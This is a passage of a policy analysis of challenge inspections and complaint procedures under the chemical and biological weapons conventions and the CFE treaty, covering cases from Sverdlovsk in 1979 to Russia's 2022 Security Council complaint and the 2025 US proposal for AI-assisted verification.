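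The OPCW has tried to find out what Russia wants from a visit. It met Russian diplomats on 18 July 2025 and sent written questions three days later. Russia answered on 17 September, only in Russian. The OPCW wrote again on 3 October, and in March 2026 Arias said the two sides were still discussing "legal and technical aspects". Territory may be one of the difficulties, because the OPCW could appear to accept Russia's claim to occupied parts of Ukraine if it visited them at Russia's invitation.

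Counter-accusations are a weak form of the retaliation that accusers might fear. They take up diplomats' time and make a documented attack easier to dismiss as part of a quarrel between enemies. Arias himself spoke of "mutual accusations" in October 2025, after three OPCW reports had confirmed CS in Ukrainian samples and none had confirmed any of Russia's claims. A government that wants to stay neutral can use that language as a reason to abstain.

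There is little sign that it has deterred Russia's critics. The 45 governments of 2021 knew how Russia had reacted over Salisbury, and five governments went further in 2026. Russia has also lost influence at the OPCW. In November 2025 it failed for the third year in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, while Ukraine was elected with 99 votes (Krychkovska (2025), in *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*).

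Fear of counter-accusations also cannot explain why governments avoid challenge inspections in particular, because Russia responded to invited visits and written questions with the same kind of accusations. A challenge inspection would add two other dangers. Russia might refuse to let the team in, leaving the accusers to decide what to do about a nuclear power in open breach of the treaty. Or it might demand an inspection in return, at a place like Porton Down, where British officials would have to protect real defence secrets. Russia has never demanded such an inspection, and nobody knows whether it would.

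The newspaper Izvestia reported on 11 November 2026 that Moscow now hopes OPCW experts will visit in 2027. If they do, they will face the same limits as at Illinka. They could confirm what is in a grenade that Russia hands them and check how Russian investigators stored it, but the laboratory results would not show who used it.

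## Biological weapons accusations before 2022

A government that suspects another of running a biological weapons programme can invoke only Articles V and VI of the BWC, and before 2022 no state had filed a complaint under Article VI. Britain and the United States did not file one even after a defector told them that the Soviet Union was running a huge biological weapons programme.

### What Articles V and VI allow

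Under Article V, members "undertake to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problems" that arise under the treaty. They can talk directly or use unspecified "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations. A member can raise a problem this way without alleging a breach.

Under Article VI, any member that "finds" another member in breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and ask the Council to consider it. The Council may then investigate. If it does, every member, including the accused, must cooperate, and the Council must report the results to all members.

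Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, points out that Article VI requires the accuser to have found a breach, but the Security Council only "may" investigate. Under the CWC, a concern is enough to request a challenge inspection. Article VI also does not describe what an investigation would involve, and members have never worked that out.

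Any UN member can already bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, so Article VI mainly adds a duty to cooperate with an investigation. That duty applies only if the Council orders an investigation, which any permanent member can veto. Article VII also depends on the Council, because members are required to assist a state only if the Council decides that a violation has put it in danger.

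Britain had wanted a more independent way to investigate complaints. In 1968 a British minister told negotiators that "no verification is possible" in the usual sense, because inspectors cannot keep accounts of living organisms that multiply. But British officials still thought that someone should investigate complaints. They considered the World Health Organization until the health minister objected that its constitution did not allow it (Zanders, 2018, *The Meaning of 'Emergency Assistance'*). Under the British draft treaty of 1969, the UN Secretary-General would have investigated alleged biological attacks and reported to the Security Council.

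*Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union greatly weakened the British plan. The final treaty bypassed the Secretary-General and sent complaints to the Security Council, where the permanent members had a veto.

Negotiators had also discussed a companion resolution in which the UN Security Council would have promised to act on complaints. Zanders writes that it would have ruled out the veto. In 1972, Britain, Poland and Yugoslavia were among the states that proposed a draft resolution on Article VI complaints to the Council, but the Council never promised in advance to act on them.

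### A meeting without a veto

Members tried to fix some of this at their first review conference, in Geneva in March 1980. Sweden proposed a consultative committee that would establish the facts of a case before the Security Council considered the politics. After hard negotiations, Sweden got part of what it wanted when the conference agreed that any member could call a meeting of experts, open to all members, to discuss a problem.

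The review conferences of 1986 and 1991 turned this right into the formal consultative meeting. A member sends its request to one or more of the treaty's three depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which look after its official documents. The depositaries must arrange an informal planning meeting within 30 days and the full meeting within 60. The states that attend share the cost. They can also ask for specialised help, for example from a UN agency, without risking a veto in the Security Council (UNIDIR, *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*, 2022).

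Neither a permanent member nor the accused government can stop such a meeting from taking place. But the meeting has no inspectors, and Zanders notes that it can resolve a dispute only if every participant agrees, including the accuser and the accused. The accused government can therefore block a verdict. In 1972, Jozef Goldblat, an expert on disarmament law, already thought direct consultation was unnecessary between friendly countries and useless between countries at war or otherwise unwilling to cooperate.

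### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat that had reached consumers without the usual inspection. The United States and Britain suspected that anthrax had escaped from a military biological weapons facility in the city.

The United States raised the matter privately with Moscow, and also in public at the end of the 1980 review conference, after members had agreed on their final declaration. The American delegate said the outbreak raised questions about whether the Soviet Union had held a lethal agent in quantities "inconsistent with the provisions of the Convention". Nicholas Sims, a British historian of the treaty, called the private talks a "dialogue of the deaf", and they resolved very little.

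The United States never filed a complaint under Article VI, probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation. The veto does not explain why the United States also declined to call a consultative meeting, which members had just given themselves the right to do. At such a meeting, the two sides would probably have repeated their accounts, with no way to test either. An accident was not itself a breach, so the United States would also have had to show that the Soviet military held more anthrax than it could justify for vaccines or other peaceful work.

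The proof came in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak, when the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a study in the journal Science. Russia had allowed outside scientists to visit, and the team mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military facility, and livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, so the researchers concluded that the anthrax had escaped into the air from the facility.

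Investigators could have collected much of this evidence in 1979 from hospital records, weather data and interviews with the victims' families, without entering a laboratory. But the Soviet government controlled access to the families and to most of the records, and it insisted that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of toxin attacks in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Zanders lists this "yellow rain" affair among the concerns that members could not address through the treaty. Both disputes led to calls for proper verification. In 1986 members settled for annual reports on laboratories and disease outbreaks, which they still exchange. Participation has grown, but only 99 of 184 members submitted a report in 2022.

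### The Soviet programme and private pressure

At that 1986 conference, the Soviet ambassador assured other members that his country had no biological weapons and did no research to develop them. Three years later, the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and revealed that nominally civilian agencies ran a network of laboratories working on biological weapons.

Leitenberg (1996) reports in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* that the Soviet Union set up most of these institutes after it had agreed to the BWC and the United States had destroyed its own stocks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet programme was by far the largest and most sophisticated ever.

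Britain and the United States now had an insider's account of a massive violation, far better evidence than they had for Sverdlovsk, but they still filed no complaint and called no consultative meeting. Instead, President George H. W. Bush and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that the programme existed.

The Soviet Union would again have vetoed a complaint. The two governments may also have wanted to protect Gorbachev, who was agreeing to large cuts in nuclear and conventional forces and had enemies at home. A public scandal could have endangered those agreements. Private pressure also came with incentives that the BWC could not offer. Under American law, the United States could help pay to destroy Russia's strategic weapons only if the president certified that Moscow was committed to complying with its arms control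 agreements.

The pressure eventually produced an admission. In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, spoke of "a lag in implementing" the BWC, and in April he issued a decree against biological programmes that broke the treaty. British and American officials still believed illegal work was going on, and in September they got Russia to sign a joint statement with them. In the statement, Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research and closed its testing site. It also said it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 per cent.

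The statement set up what became known as the trilateral process. Each country could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, with unrestricted access. Leitenberg describes these visits as essentially challenge inspections with some caveats. Reciprocal visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had agreed on principles for them.

British and American inspectors who visited Russia in 1993 and 1994 found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" and with military links. This supported what defectors had described, including two more who had left since 1992. According to UNIDIR, the wider process also led Russia to officially acknowledge the past offensive programme in 1992, in its annual report to BWC members, and to drop a Soviet reservation to the Geneva Protocol that had preserved the right to retaliate with biological weapons.

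The inspectors could not tell whether the programme had ended, because Russia kept them out of its military laboratories. Zilinskas, an American specialist on the Soviet programme, writes that the defectors and other scientists who spoke out had revealed only its supposedly civilian part. The Ministry of Defence had run the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. In May 1995 Russia agreed in principle to visits to military sites, and the governments planned the first for August, but none had taken place by May 1996.

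The process stopped after three rounds of visits. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector who had taken part, later wrote that it had "failed dramatically". The three governments had set up working groups but had no council that could order a visit over Russia's objections. Because the visits were reciprocal, Russia could also claim access to sensitive sites in the other two countries. Russian officials had already visited Fort Detrick, the centre of American biological defence research.

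The United States continued to doubt Russia's word. In April 2002 it decided not to certify that Russia was complying with the BWC, which held up some American aid for securing Russian weapons (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*). It again did not lodge a complaint. Private pressure had gained access to laboratories that Article VI could not have reached, but only while Russia saw some advantage in allowing it.

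### Cuba and the crop insects

Cuba was the first country to use the formal consultative meeting. On 21 October 1996 an American aircraft of a type used to spray drug crops crossed Cuba with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman and then Colombia. A Cuban airline crew saw it release what looked like smoke. On 18 December officials in the province of Matanzas noticed an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a tiny crop pest that spread quickly around the island and damaged the potato harvest.

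Cuba suspected that the aircraft had dropped the insects and asked the United States for an explanation on 26 December. In February the United States answered that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below and had used a smoke generator to mark his position. Cuba rejected this account and wrote to the UN Secretary-General in April, accusing the United States of biological warfare. The State Department dismissed the accusation as "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June Cuba asked Russia, as a depositary, to convene a consultative meeting.

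The public evidence for the charge was weak. Cuba could point to the flight, the smoke and the arrival of a new pest about two months later, but nothing tied the insects to the aircraft. In its report to the UN, reprinted in the American socialist newspaper The Militant, Cuba acknowledged that the insect came from Asia and had been spreading since 1985 through parts of the Caribbean, including Haiti. It could have reached Cuba with trade, travellers or the wind.

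The BWC plainly covers germs and toxins but does not mention insects. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), an article by Zanders based on the confidential meeting documents, reports that some governments doubted the treaty applied. They agreed to hear the accusation anyway and left the question open. The United States did the same, although it could have cited this doubt to try to keep the accusation out of the meeting.

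About 80 members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997. Ian Soutar, the British ambassador, chaired the meeting. Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their cases, followed by further statements and comments from other members. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States opposed this, arguing that it had already supplied the facts, and the meeting did not take the request further.

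Members disagreed on whether they had finished. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) says that some thought they had too little time to resolve everything, while others thought that simply holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. They gave themselves another month to submit written observations, including from their own technical experts, but only about a dozen did. Several found no causal link between the flight and the insects or considered the charge unsubstantiated, while others were unconvinced or could not decide.

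On 15 December Soutar reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". He blamed the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time, among other things. Outside help might have reduced both difficulties, but nobody asked a UN agency for specialised advice. Cuba did not ask the UN Secretary-General to use his separate power to investigate alleged attacks, and it did not go to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto. The United States did not ask for an independent genetic comparison of the Cuban insects with those elsewhere in the Caribbean, which might have shown where the Cuban ones came from.

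The meeting failed to establish what had happened, but Zanders thinks it worked well for managing the conflict. Cuba had its hearing, the United States answered, and neither pursued the matter further under the treaty.

Cuba accused the United States openly, whereas Britain and the United States had much stronger evidence against Moscow and kept it private, at least at first. Cuba was already on bad terms with Washington, so it had little goodwill to lose, and it could gain an international audience. A government's readiness to use a formal procedure may therefore indicate very little about the strength of its case.

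### The inspection protocol abandoned in 2001

Soutar ended his report by saying that the experience showed the need for an effective protocol to the BWC. Members were already negotiating one. Preparations had begun in 1991, when the third review conference asked government experts to study possible ways of checking compliance. The experts assessed 21 measures and concluded that no single one could verify that a state was keeping to the treaty, but that some combinations could. In 1994 members set up a negotiating group, open to all of them, to draft a binding agreement.

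The draft protocol would have created a biological counterpart to the OPCW, with the same main bodies. Members would have declared relevant sites and received visits, and a member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation. Specialists would then have gathered facts before a case reached the Security Council, as Sweden had sought in 1980.

Negotiators disagreed over how easily the council should be able to stop an investigation. Some wanted a red-light rule, as in the CWC, under which an investigation would go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. Others wanted a green-light rule, under which each investigation would need a vote to approve it, because they worried about unfounded accusations and about inspectors learning the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

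After the 1997 meeting on Cuba's case, more than 60 of the roughly 80 governments that attended sent in no opinion. If a future council had responded the same way, a red-light rule would have let nearly every investigation proceed, while a green-light rule would have stopped nearly all of them. The red-light rule would have let through weak cases like Cuba's as well as strong ones, so governments that feared abuse had some reason to prefer a green-light rule.

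In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He said the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2025). He argued that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries that wanted such weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. According to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau 2002), other governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well as the text.

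Mahley's argument was stronger against routine checks than against investigations prompted by a specific suspicion. A declared vaccine plant could switch to weapons work and back between routine visits. But the trilateral visits had found suspicious facilities in Russia, although defectors had first told the visitors where to look, and Meselson's team had traced the source of an outbreak long after the event.

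The worry about secrets was easier to understand, because international inspectors might have asked to see some American biological defence research. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that this research came close to the limits of the treaty. Diplomatic sources told Rissanen that the United States had left this work out of its annual reports to other members.

The United States proposed an alternative at the review conference that November. An international team commissioned by the UN Secretary-General would investigate suspicious disease outbreaks and alleged attacks. The state under investigation would have to give access to the site of the outbreak but would keep control of the area. This could have helped at Sverdlovsk but would not have reached the laboratories Pasechnik described, because the proposal did not cover suspicious facilities. The European Union wanted to include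 such facilities, while Iran and others wanted a comprehensive binding agreement.

These differences became irrelevant when, less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed that members meet annually, on condition that they end the negotiating group's mandate. The proposal dismayed delegates from every region, and the conference adjourned for almost a year.

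In January 2002 John Bolton told the Conference on Disarmament that the United States would "flatly oppose flawed diplomatic arrangements" that claimed to strengthen the BWC. That month he also praised the CWC's challenge inspections before the same body. American officials accepted the CWC's unused right to inspect chemical sites but rejected new inspections of biological ones.

Members have not agreed on inspections since. At a 2019 meeting, some still wanted to resume negotiations and thought the old draft could serve as a basis. Others considered new talks unrealistic, and some said the 2001 text had been far from consensus, according to the United Nations report on the meeting (2019). The American rejection ended the negotiations, but other governments also had unresolved objections.

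## Russia's 2022 complaint to the Security Council

In 2022 Russia used both of the BWC's formal procedures, a consultative meeting and then an Article VI complaint, to accuse the United States and Ukraine of working on biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The evidence it published was weak, and it made the accusation while its army was invading Ukraine.

### The laboratories

The US Department of Defense had in fact helped to fund the laboratories. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States started a "threat reduction" programme to secure the weapons and dangerous materials left in the new states and to find civilian work for weapons scientists. In 2005 the department signed an agreement with Ukraine's health ministry to prevent the spread of dangerous germs and the skills to weaponise them.

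Russia took part in similar projects with the United States for nearly two decades but had turned against them by about 2010. Zanders traces its accusations about such laboratories to Georgia in 2008. Ukraine became a target in October 2013, when an online article denounced plans for a laboratory near Kharkiv as part of an American weapons network.

On 6 March 2022, ten days into the invasion, Russia announced that it had found signs of an "emergency clean-up" at Ukrainian laboratories. Ukrainian scientists had indeed been destroying germ samples. According to Zanders, they were following advice from the World Health Organization, which feared that shelling or untrained soldiers could release the germs.

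Russia took the matter to the Security Council on 11 March. Its ambassador described a network of at least 30 laboratories running experiments to make plague, anthrax and cholera more dangerous. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, answered that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia called further meetings on 18 March and 13 May, and at the May meeting it cited the laboratories as a justification for the war.

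Other governments took Nakamitsu's answer seriously, but her office had no mandate or capacity to investigate. Russia pointed out that the office relied on Ukraine's own annual reports and could not check them. This was a fair description of the BWC, but it did not support Russia's accusation.

Russia's dossier eventually ran to more than 300 pages. Russia said it had captured many of the documents in Ukrainian laboratories and that they were secret. Zanders found that many had been available for years on public websites, including that of the American embassy in Kyiv. Ukraine had also described its work on highly contagious germs in papers for BWC meetings in 2004.

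### The meeting in Geneva

Zanders found no sign that Russia consulted Ukraine or the United States during the first months of the war, although Article V commits members to consult. On 13 June, Russia sent the United States a list of questions and asked for answers within ten days. The United States replied on the tenth day that the attached documents were mostly unreadable. It asked for legible copies and promised to respond within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting.

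The meeting took place from 5 to 9 September under a Hungarian chair. It was closed to the public, but governments published more than 70 papers, so outsiders know far more about it than about Cuba's hearing in 1997. The biosecurity researcher Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, lists the four issues Russia concentrated on:

- an American patent that Russia said could have uses in biological warfare
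- germ collections in Ukrainian laboratories that, according to Russia, had little to do with the main diseases found in Ukraine
- a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol
- American military funding for Ukrainian laboratories

Ukraine and the United States replied with written statements and technical presentations. They argued that the funding supported public health and biological safety, the kind of peaceful cooperation that Article X of the BWC encourages. Just before the meeting, they had defended such programmes in a joint statement with eight other participating countries, including Iraq, the Philippines and Uganda. Britain added its own technical analysis of Russia's documents.

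Russia's four points were at most reasons to ask questions. A patent does not show that anyone built the invention, and a sprayer needs a biological agent before it becomes a biological weapon. Laboratories need samples of foreign diseases to recognise them when they arrive. The military funding looked the most suspicious, but it had a documented purpose, and Russia had once taken part in the same kind of cooperation.

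According to Zanders, the Russian delegation kept raising new issues while the other two delegations answered earlier ones. On the first day, delegates discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the meeting's outcome.

Lentzos went through the published statements and sorted the 89 members present, plus Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it:

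| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| Alleged a breach | 1 (Russia) |
| Denied the allegation as the accused | 2 (Ukraine and the United States) |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure and wanted more answers | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the treaty and its procedures without taking sides | 12 |
| Took no public position | 25 |

News reports said that 35 states sided with the United States and seven with Russia. Lentzos considers this misleading, because none of the seven had said that the United States or Ukraine broke the treaty. Even Syria, which owed Russia a great deal for protecting it at the Security Council, only praised Russia's presentations and complained that the two accused states had not seriously tried to answer.

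The meeting's final report recorded no consensus, so like Cuba's hearing it ended without a verdict.

### The complaint and the vote

On 24 October Russia filed its complaint with the Security Council. Lentzos notes that the evidence was the same as in Geneva. Russia attached a draft resolution to set up a commission of inquiry of all 15 Council members, with a report due by 30 November. That would have made the findings available to the BWC's review conference, which opened on 28 November.

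The draft named no chair and did not explain how the commission would work. Russia and the United States would have been members, but not Ukraine. On 27 October the Russian ambassador spoke of "dispatching" the commission, the only hint that it might visit the laboratories. Zanders points out that a UN team would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter, even in areas under Russian occupation. The team would also have had no reliable way to tell whether anyone had tampered with the evidence since Russian troops took over.

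*Ukraine* (2022), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes two rounds of talks on the draft resolution. Some members wanted a precise mandate for the commission it would create, because that commission would be the model for any later one. Russia put the draft to a vote without changing it. In *Explanation of vote by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy*, Russia's deputy ambassador accused Western governments of sabotaging the talks out of fear of an investigation.

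On 2 November Russia and China voted for the draft, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. The ten elected members abstained, as they had agreed beforehand, according to Zanders. The draft needed nine votes, so their abstentions alone were enough to defeat it.

Lawyers and diplomats have disagreed about whether the three votes against the draft were vetoes. The Council's president announced that it had failed "to obtain the required number of votes" and did not mention a veto. Zanders infers that the Council treated the vote as procedural. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, so if he is right, any nine members could order an investigation under Article VI, even of the United States or Russia.

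Security Council Report offers a simpler explanation, that a permanent member's vote against a draft does not count as a veto if the draft has fewer than nine votes in favour, because it would fail anyway. This is more convincing because the president's wording would fit any draft that fell short of nine votes, and because lawyers generally regard a decision to investigate as one that permanent members can veto. Legal experts from at least one permanent member took that view of the Russian draft.

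### Support for the right to complain

After the vote, several governments defended Article VI but rejected Russia's use of it. Their statements are in the UN Security Council's official record, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022). Mexico said the lack of a precedent was no reason to dismiss a complaint. But it found no credible evidence in this one, thought 28 days far too short for an investigation, and objected that Russia would be judging its own case. It suggested the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq as a better model, because the Council had set out the inspectors' mandate in detail.

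Ireland affirmed any member's right to complain but said this complaint had "no validity". Norway read the documents, concluded that they pointed to peaceful cooperation, and abstained to protect "future good-faith requests" under Article VI. Britain voted against the draft, but its ambassador still called Article VI an important way to deal with "real, valid concerns" (Woodward, 2022, *Russia's allegations have no credible basis in fact*).

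The record is more mixed than Lentzos's conclusion that 13 of the 15 members thought the allegations lacked evidence. India said members should settle such matters through consultation and wanted a protocol with real verification. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how an Article VI investigation should work before the Council started one. Kenya called for impartial investigation of any credible allegation. Gabon did not explain its vote, but it had asked for an independent inquiry six days earlier. These governments did not say the evidence was worthless, though some may have privately thought so.

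China called Russia's request "reasonable and legitimate" but did not endorse the accusation itself. *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, which Zanders wrote for The Trench soon after the vote, suggests that China had an interest in the precedent, because a commission made up of the whole Council would always include China, even when China was the country under investigation.

### Whether Russia and the United States should have voted

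A rule in the UN Charter could have kept both countries from voting. Under Article 27(3), a party to a dispute "shall abstain from voting" when the Council acts under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. A permanent member that is party to the dispute would therefore lose its veto. The rule does not apply under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and military force.

Russia's draft mentioned neither chapter. It asked only for an investigation, and Chapter VI explicitly empowers the Council to investigate disputes, so there is a good legal argument that Russia and the United States should both have abstained. Neither did, and no other member raised the point when the Council voted.

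Their abstention would not have changed the result. The table shows what would have happened in some other cases, assuming the usual view that permanent members can veto an investigation.

| Case | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 2 | 3 | Fails, with fewer than nine votes |
| Russia and the United States abstain | 1 | 2 | Fails, with fewer than nine votes |
| They abstain, and all ten non-permanent members vote for it | 11 | 2 | Fails, because France and Britain veto it |
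| The same, but France and Britain also abstain | 11 | 0 | Passes |

The abstention rule in Article 27(3) would most constrain a permanent member with no ally among the other four. The Soviet Union was in that position in 1980, when the United States raised the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. If the Council had followed the rule, both countries would have had to abstain, and nine of the remaining 13 members could have ordered an investigation.

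But the Council has largely stopped following the abstention rule. Nearly all the known cases of a member abstaining because of it date from 1946 to 1960. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway said afterwards that Russia should have abstained, but this had no effect. To enforce the rule, the Council would first have to decide that a dispute existed and who the parties were, and the permanent members claim a veto over that decision as well.

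The draft was certain to fail, so in November 2022 the United States could have abstained without risk and challenged Russia to do the same. Abstaining might have revived the abstention rule, but it would also have given other governments an argument for denying the United States its veto in a later dispute.

### Abuse of the procedure

Russia did not get its commission, so in that respect its abuse of the procedure failed. Russia also lost some standing, because even governments that had avoided criticising it over the war declined to support the draft. But both outcomes depended largely on how weak Russia's case was. A government with more convincing forgeries, or one willing to negotiate the commission's mandate, might have won over some of the ten abstainers.

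Russia also got a good deal of publicity, most of which did not depend on Article VI. Any Council member can ask for a meeting, and Russia had already called three on the laboratories before it complained. Tightening the BWC's complaint rules would therefore do little to stop a permanent member from using the Council for propaganda. Tighter rules would affect ordinary members more, since they have fewer other ways to get a hearing.

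Some standards that Council members set in 2022 could also hinder an honest complaint. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any investigation, and Norway looked for "probable cause". These demands are reasonable, and Vladimir Pasechnik's account of the Soviet programme would probably have met them. A government whose only evidence was satellite images or a suspicious outbreak might not meet them, although it would have the most to gain from an investigation.

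In The Trench, Zanders also proposed that a member could not use evidence in an Article VI complaint if another formal body had already found it inconclusive or insufficient. This would have stopped Russia in 2022. However, a guilty government can make a consultative meeting end inconclusively by refusing to agree to a verdict, and under Zanders's rule it could then use that outcome to keep the evidence from the Security Council. An honest accuser would do better to skip the meeting and go straight to the Council, which the BWC allows.

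The accusations may also have discouraged laboratory aid. Zanders reports that several developing countries worried that an investigation without a proper mandate would cast suspicion on legitimate projects under Article X. A health ministry that accepts foreign money for a disease laboratory now has reason to fear that a hostile neighbour will call the laboratory a weapons site.

The damage to the treaty was clearest at the review conference a few weeks later. Russia would not let the final document mention the outcome of the consultative meeting or the Council vote, and other governments blocked the wording Russia wanted. As a result, members did not agree on a review of how the treaty was working. In August 2023 Russia resubmitted its questions for the United States and Ukraine, this time to a BWC working group. It said it could restart the consultations whenever it had new evidence.

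The BWC also did little to help the two accused governments. They persuaded most of those who spoke in Geneva, but no independent body had examined the laboratories, so none could confirm their account. The next government to complain will face the same questions about who investigates, for how long and with what access.

### Compliance talks since 2022

The 2022 review conference set up the working group to strengthen the treaty before the next review in 2027. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven subjects. The group was the first real opportunity to discuss verification since the United States rejected the draft protocol in 2001.

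By December 2025 the group had a draft report, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). Among other ideas, the draft suggested creating another working group on compliance and verification, which could develop specific measures, including legally binding ones. Accepting this idea would commit members only to further negotiations. The group did not finish the report that month. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of all BWC members, and the meeting closed after one of its three planned days.

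Members scheduled three more week-long sessions for 2026. At the second, in August, they made progress on a system for reviewing new science and technology but remained far apart on controls over the transfer of biological materials. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported that only five days of negotiation remained. On 7 December 2026, during the last session in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the treaty still offered no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

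### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised delegates because American governments had resisted talks on verification for more than two decades. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

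Fluegel, a biotechnology researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, did not expect AI to solve the verification problem. He still thought BWC members should use the president's interest while it lasted, for example by asking for American AI tools to help poorer countries prepare their annual reports. When he wrote in early December, the United States had taken no further public action.

The American delegation gave the details on 15 December at a lunchtime event it held in Geneva. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he raised verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI there. The United States submitted no working paper, and no detailed American plan was public by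 early December 2026.

Some of DiNanno's suggestions could be useful. Software could compare the annual reports with scientific papers and purchasing records far faster than the few officials who now read them. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* objects that AI cannot create a verification system that members have not agreed to.

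A government running a secret programme would also leave it out of its reports. AI might still detect a suspicious purchase or a group of scientists who had suddenly stopped publishing, but someone would have to visit the laboratory to find out the reason, and the host government could refuse the visit.

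## Treaties whose inspections on demand were used

Some other agreements also let states inspect one another at short notice, and governments have done so regularly under two of them, one on conventional forces in Europe and one on Antarctica. Under both, a government can demand an inspection without saying that it suspects a violation. Governments and international officials have made far less use of the procedures that begin with a suspicion, which exist for nuclear programmes and for chemical and biological attacks.

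### Conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each member declared its units and depots, and other members sent teams to count the weapons there. No member could refuse an inspection of a declared site.

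The treaty had its own kind of challenge inspection for weapons hidden elsewhere. The *Protocol on Inspection*, which the Federation of American Scientists has copied online from the treaty text, contains the rules. The inspecting state announced its team's arrival at least 36 hours ahead but did not say where the team wanted to go. Between one and 16 hours after landing, the team named an area of up to 65 square kilometres. It had to describe the area's boundaries but did not have to give a reason.

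The host then had two hours to accept or refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Periods* explains that negotiators let hosts refuse in order to protect states from inspectors whose real interest had nothing to do with the treaty. A host that refused had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons covered by the treaty, which would have been hard if the other side had satellite photographs of tanks there. The team could immediately name another place, and the refused inspection did not count against any quota.

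The quotas limited how many inspections a country had to receive and made it normal to receive some. From 1996 each member had to accept yearly inspections of up to 15 per cent of the number of units and depots it declared, and up to 23 per cent of those inspections could be challenge inspections. A country with 300 units and depots had to accept up to 45 inspections a year, of which up to ten could be challenge inspections. Even a country with very few units could be required to accept one of each kind. No single state could use more than half of another's quota.

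The American record is the best guide to how often states used the challenge inspections. Between July 1992 and March 1996 the United States carried out 16 challenge inspections and 116 inspections of declared sites, according to figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. The first challenge inspection was in Belarus in 1992. Nobody kept a full count for all members in the early years, and the published totals conflict. Members reported more than 2,500 inspections of all kinds by May 1996. An undated NATO statement from some years later puts the total at over 3,500, while IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, counts about 5,700 by 1999. The totals may differ because some include visits to watch the destruction of surplus weapons.

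During an inspection, hosts could cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors out of any room whose only doors were less than two metres wide, too narrow for a tank. American inspectors found that hosts often declared prisons sensitive areas. These limits were easier to accept than managed access at a chemical plant, because inspectors who only need to count tanks have little reason to search small spaces.

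Members also made the inspections less of a contest between two sides. From 1993 NATO countries invited inspectors from former Warsaw Pact states to join their teams, so an inspected government could find its own allies among the inspectors. Germany opened more than half of its inspections to these inspectors. NATO also gave most of the treaty's eastern members access to its database of inspection reports.

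Dunay, in *The CFE Process after the Second Review Conference of the Treaty*, reports that nearly 94 per cent of inspections left no doubt about compliance and that the violations had little strategic importance. But fighting during Russia's wars in Chechnya made inspections impossible in the surrounding region, where inspectors had most reason to look. Russia exceeded the treaty's limits there, and other members learned by how much from Russia's own figures.

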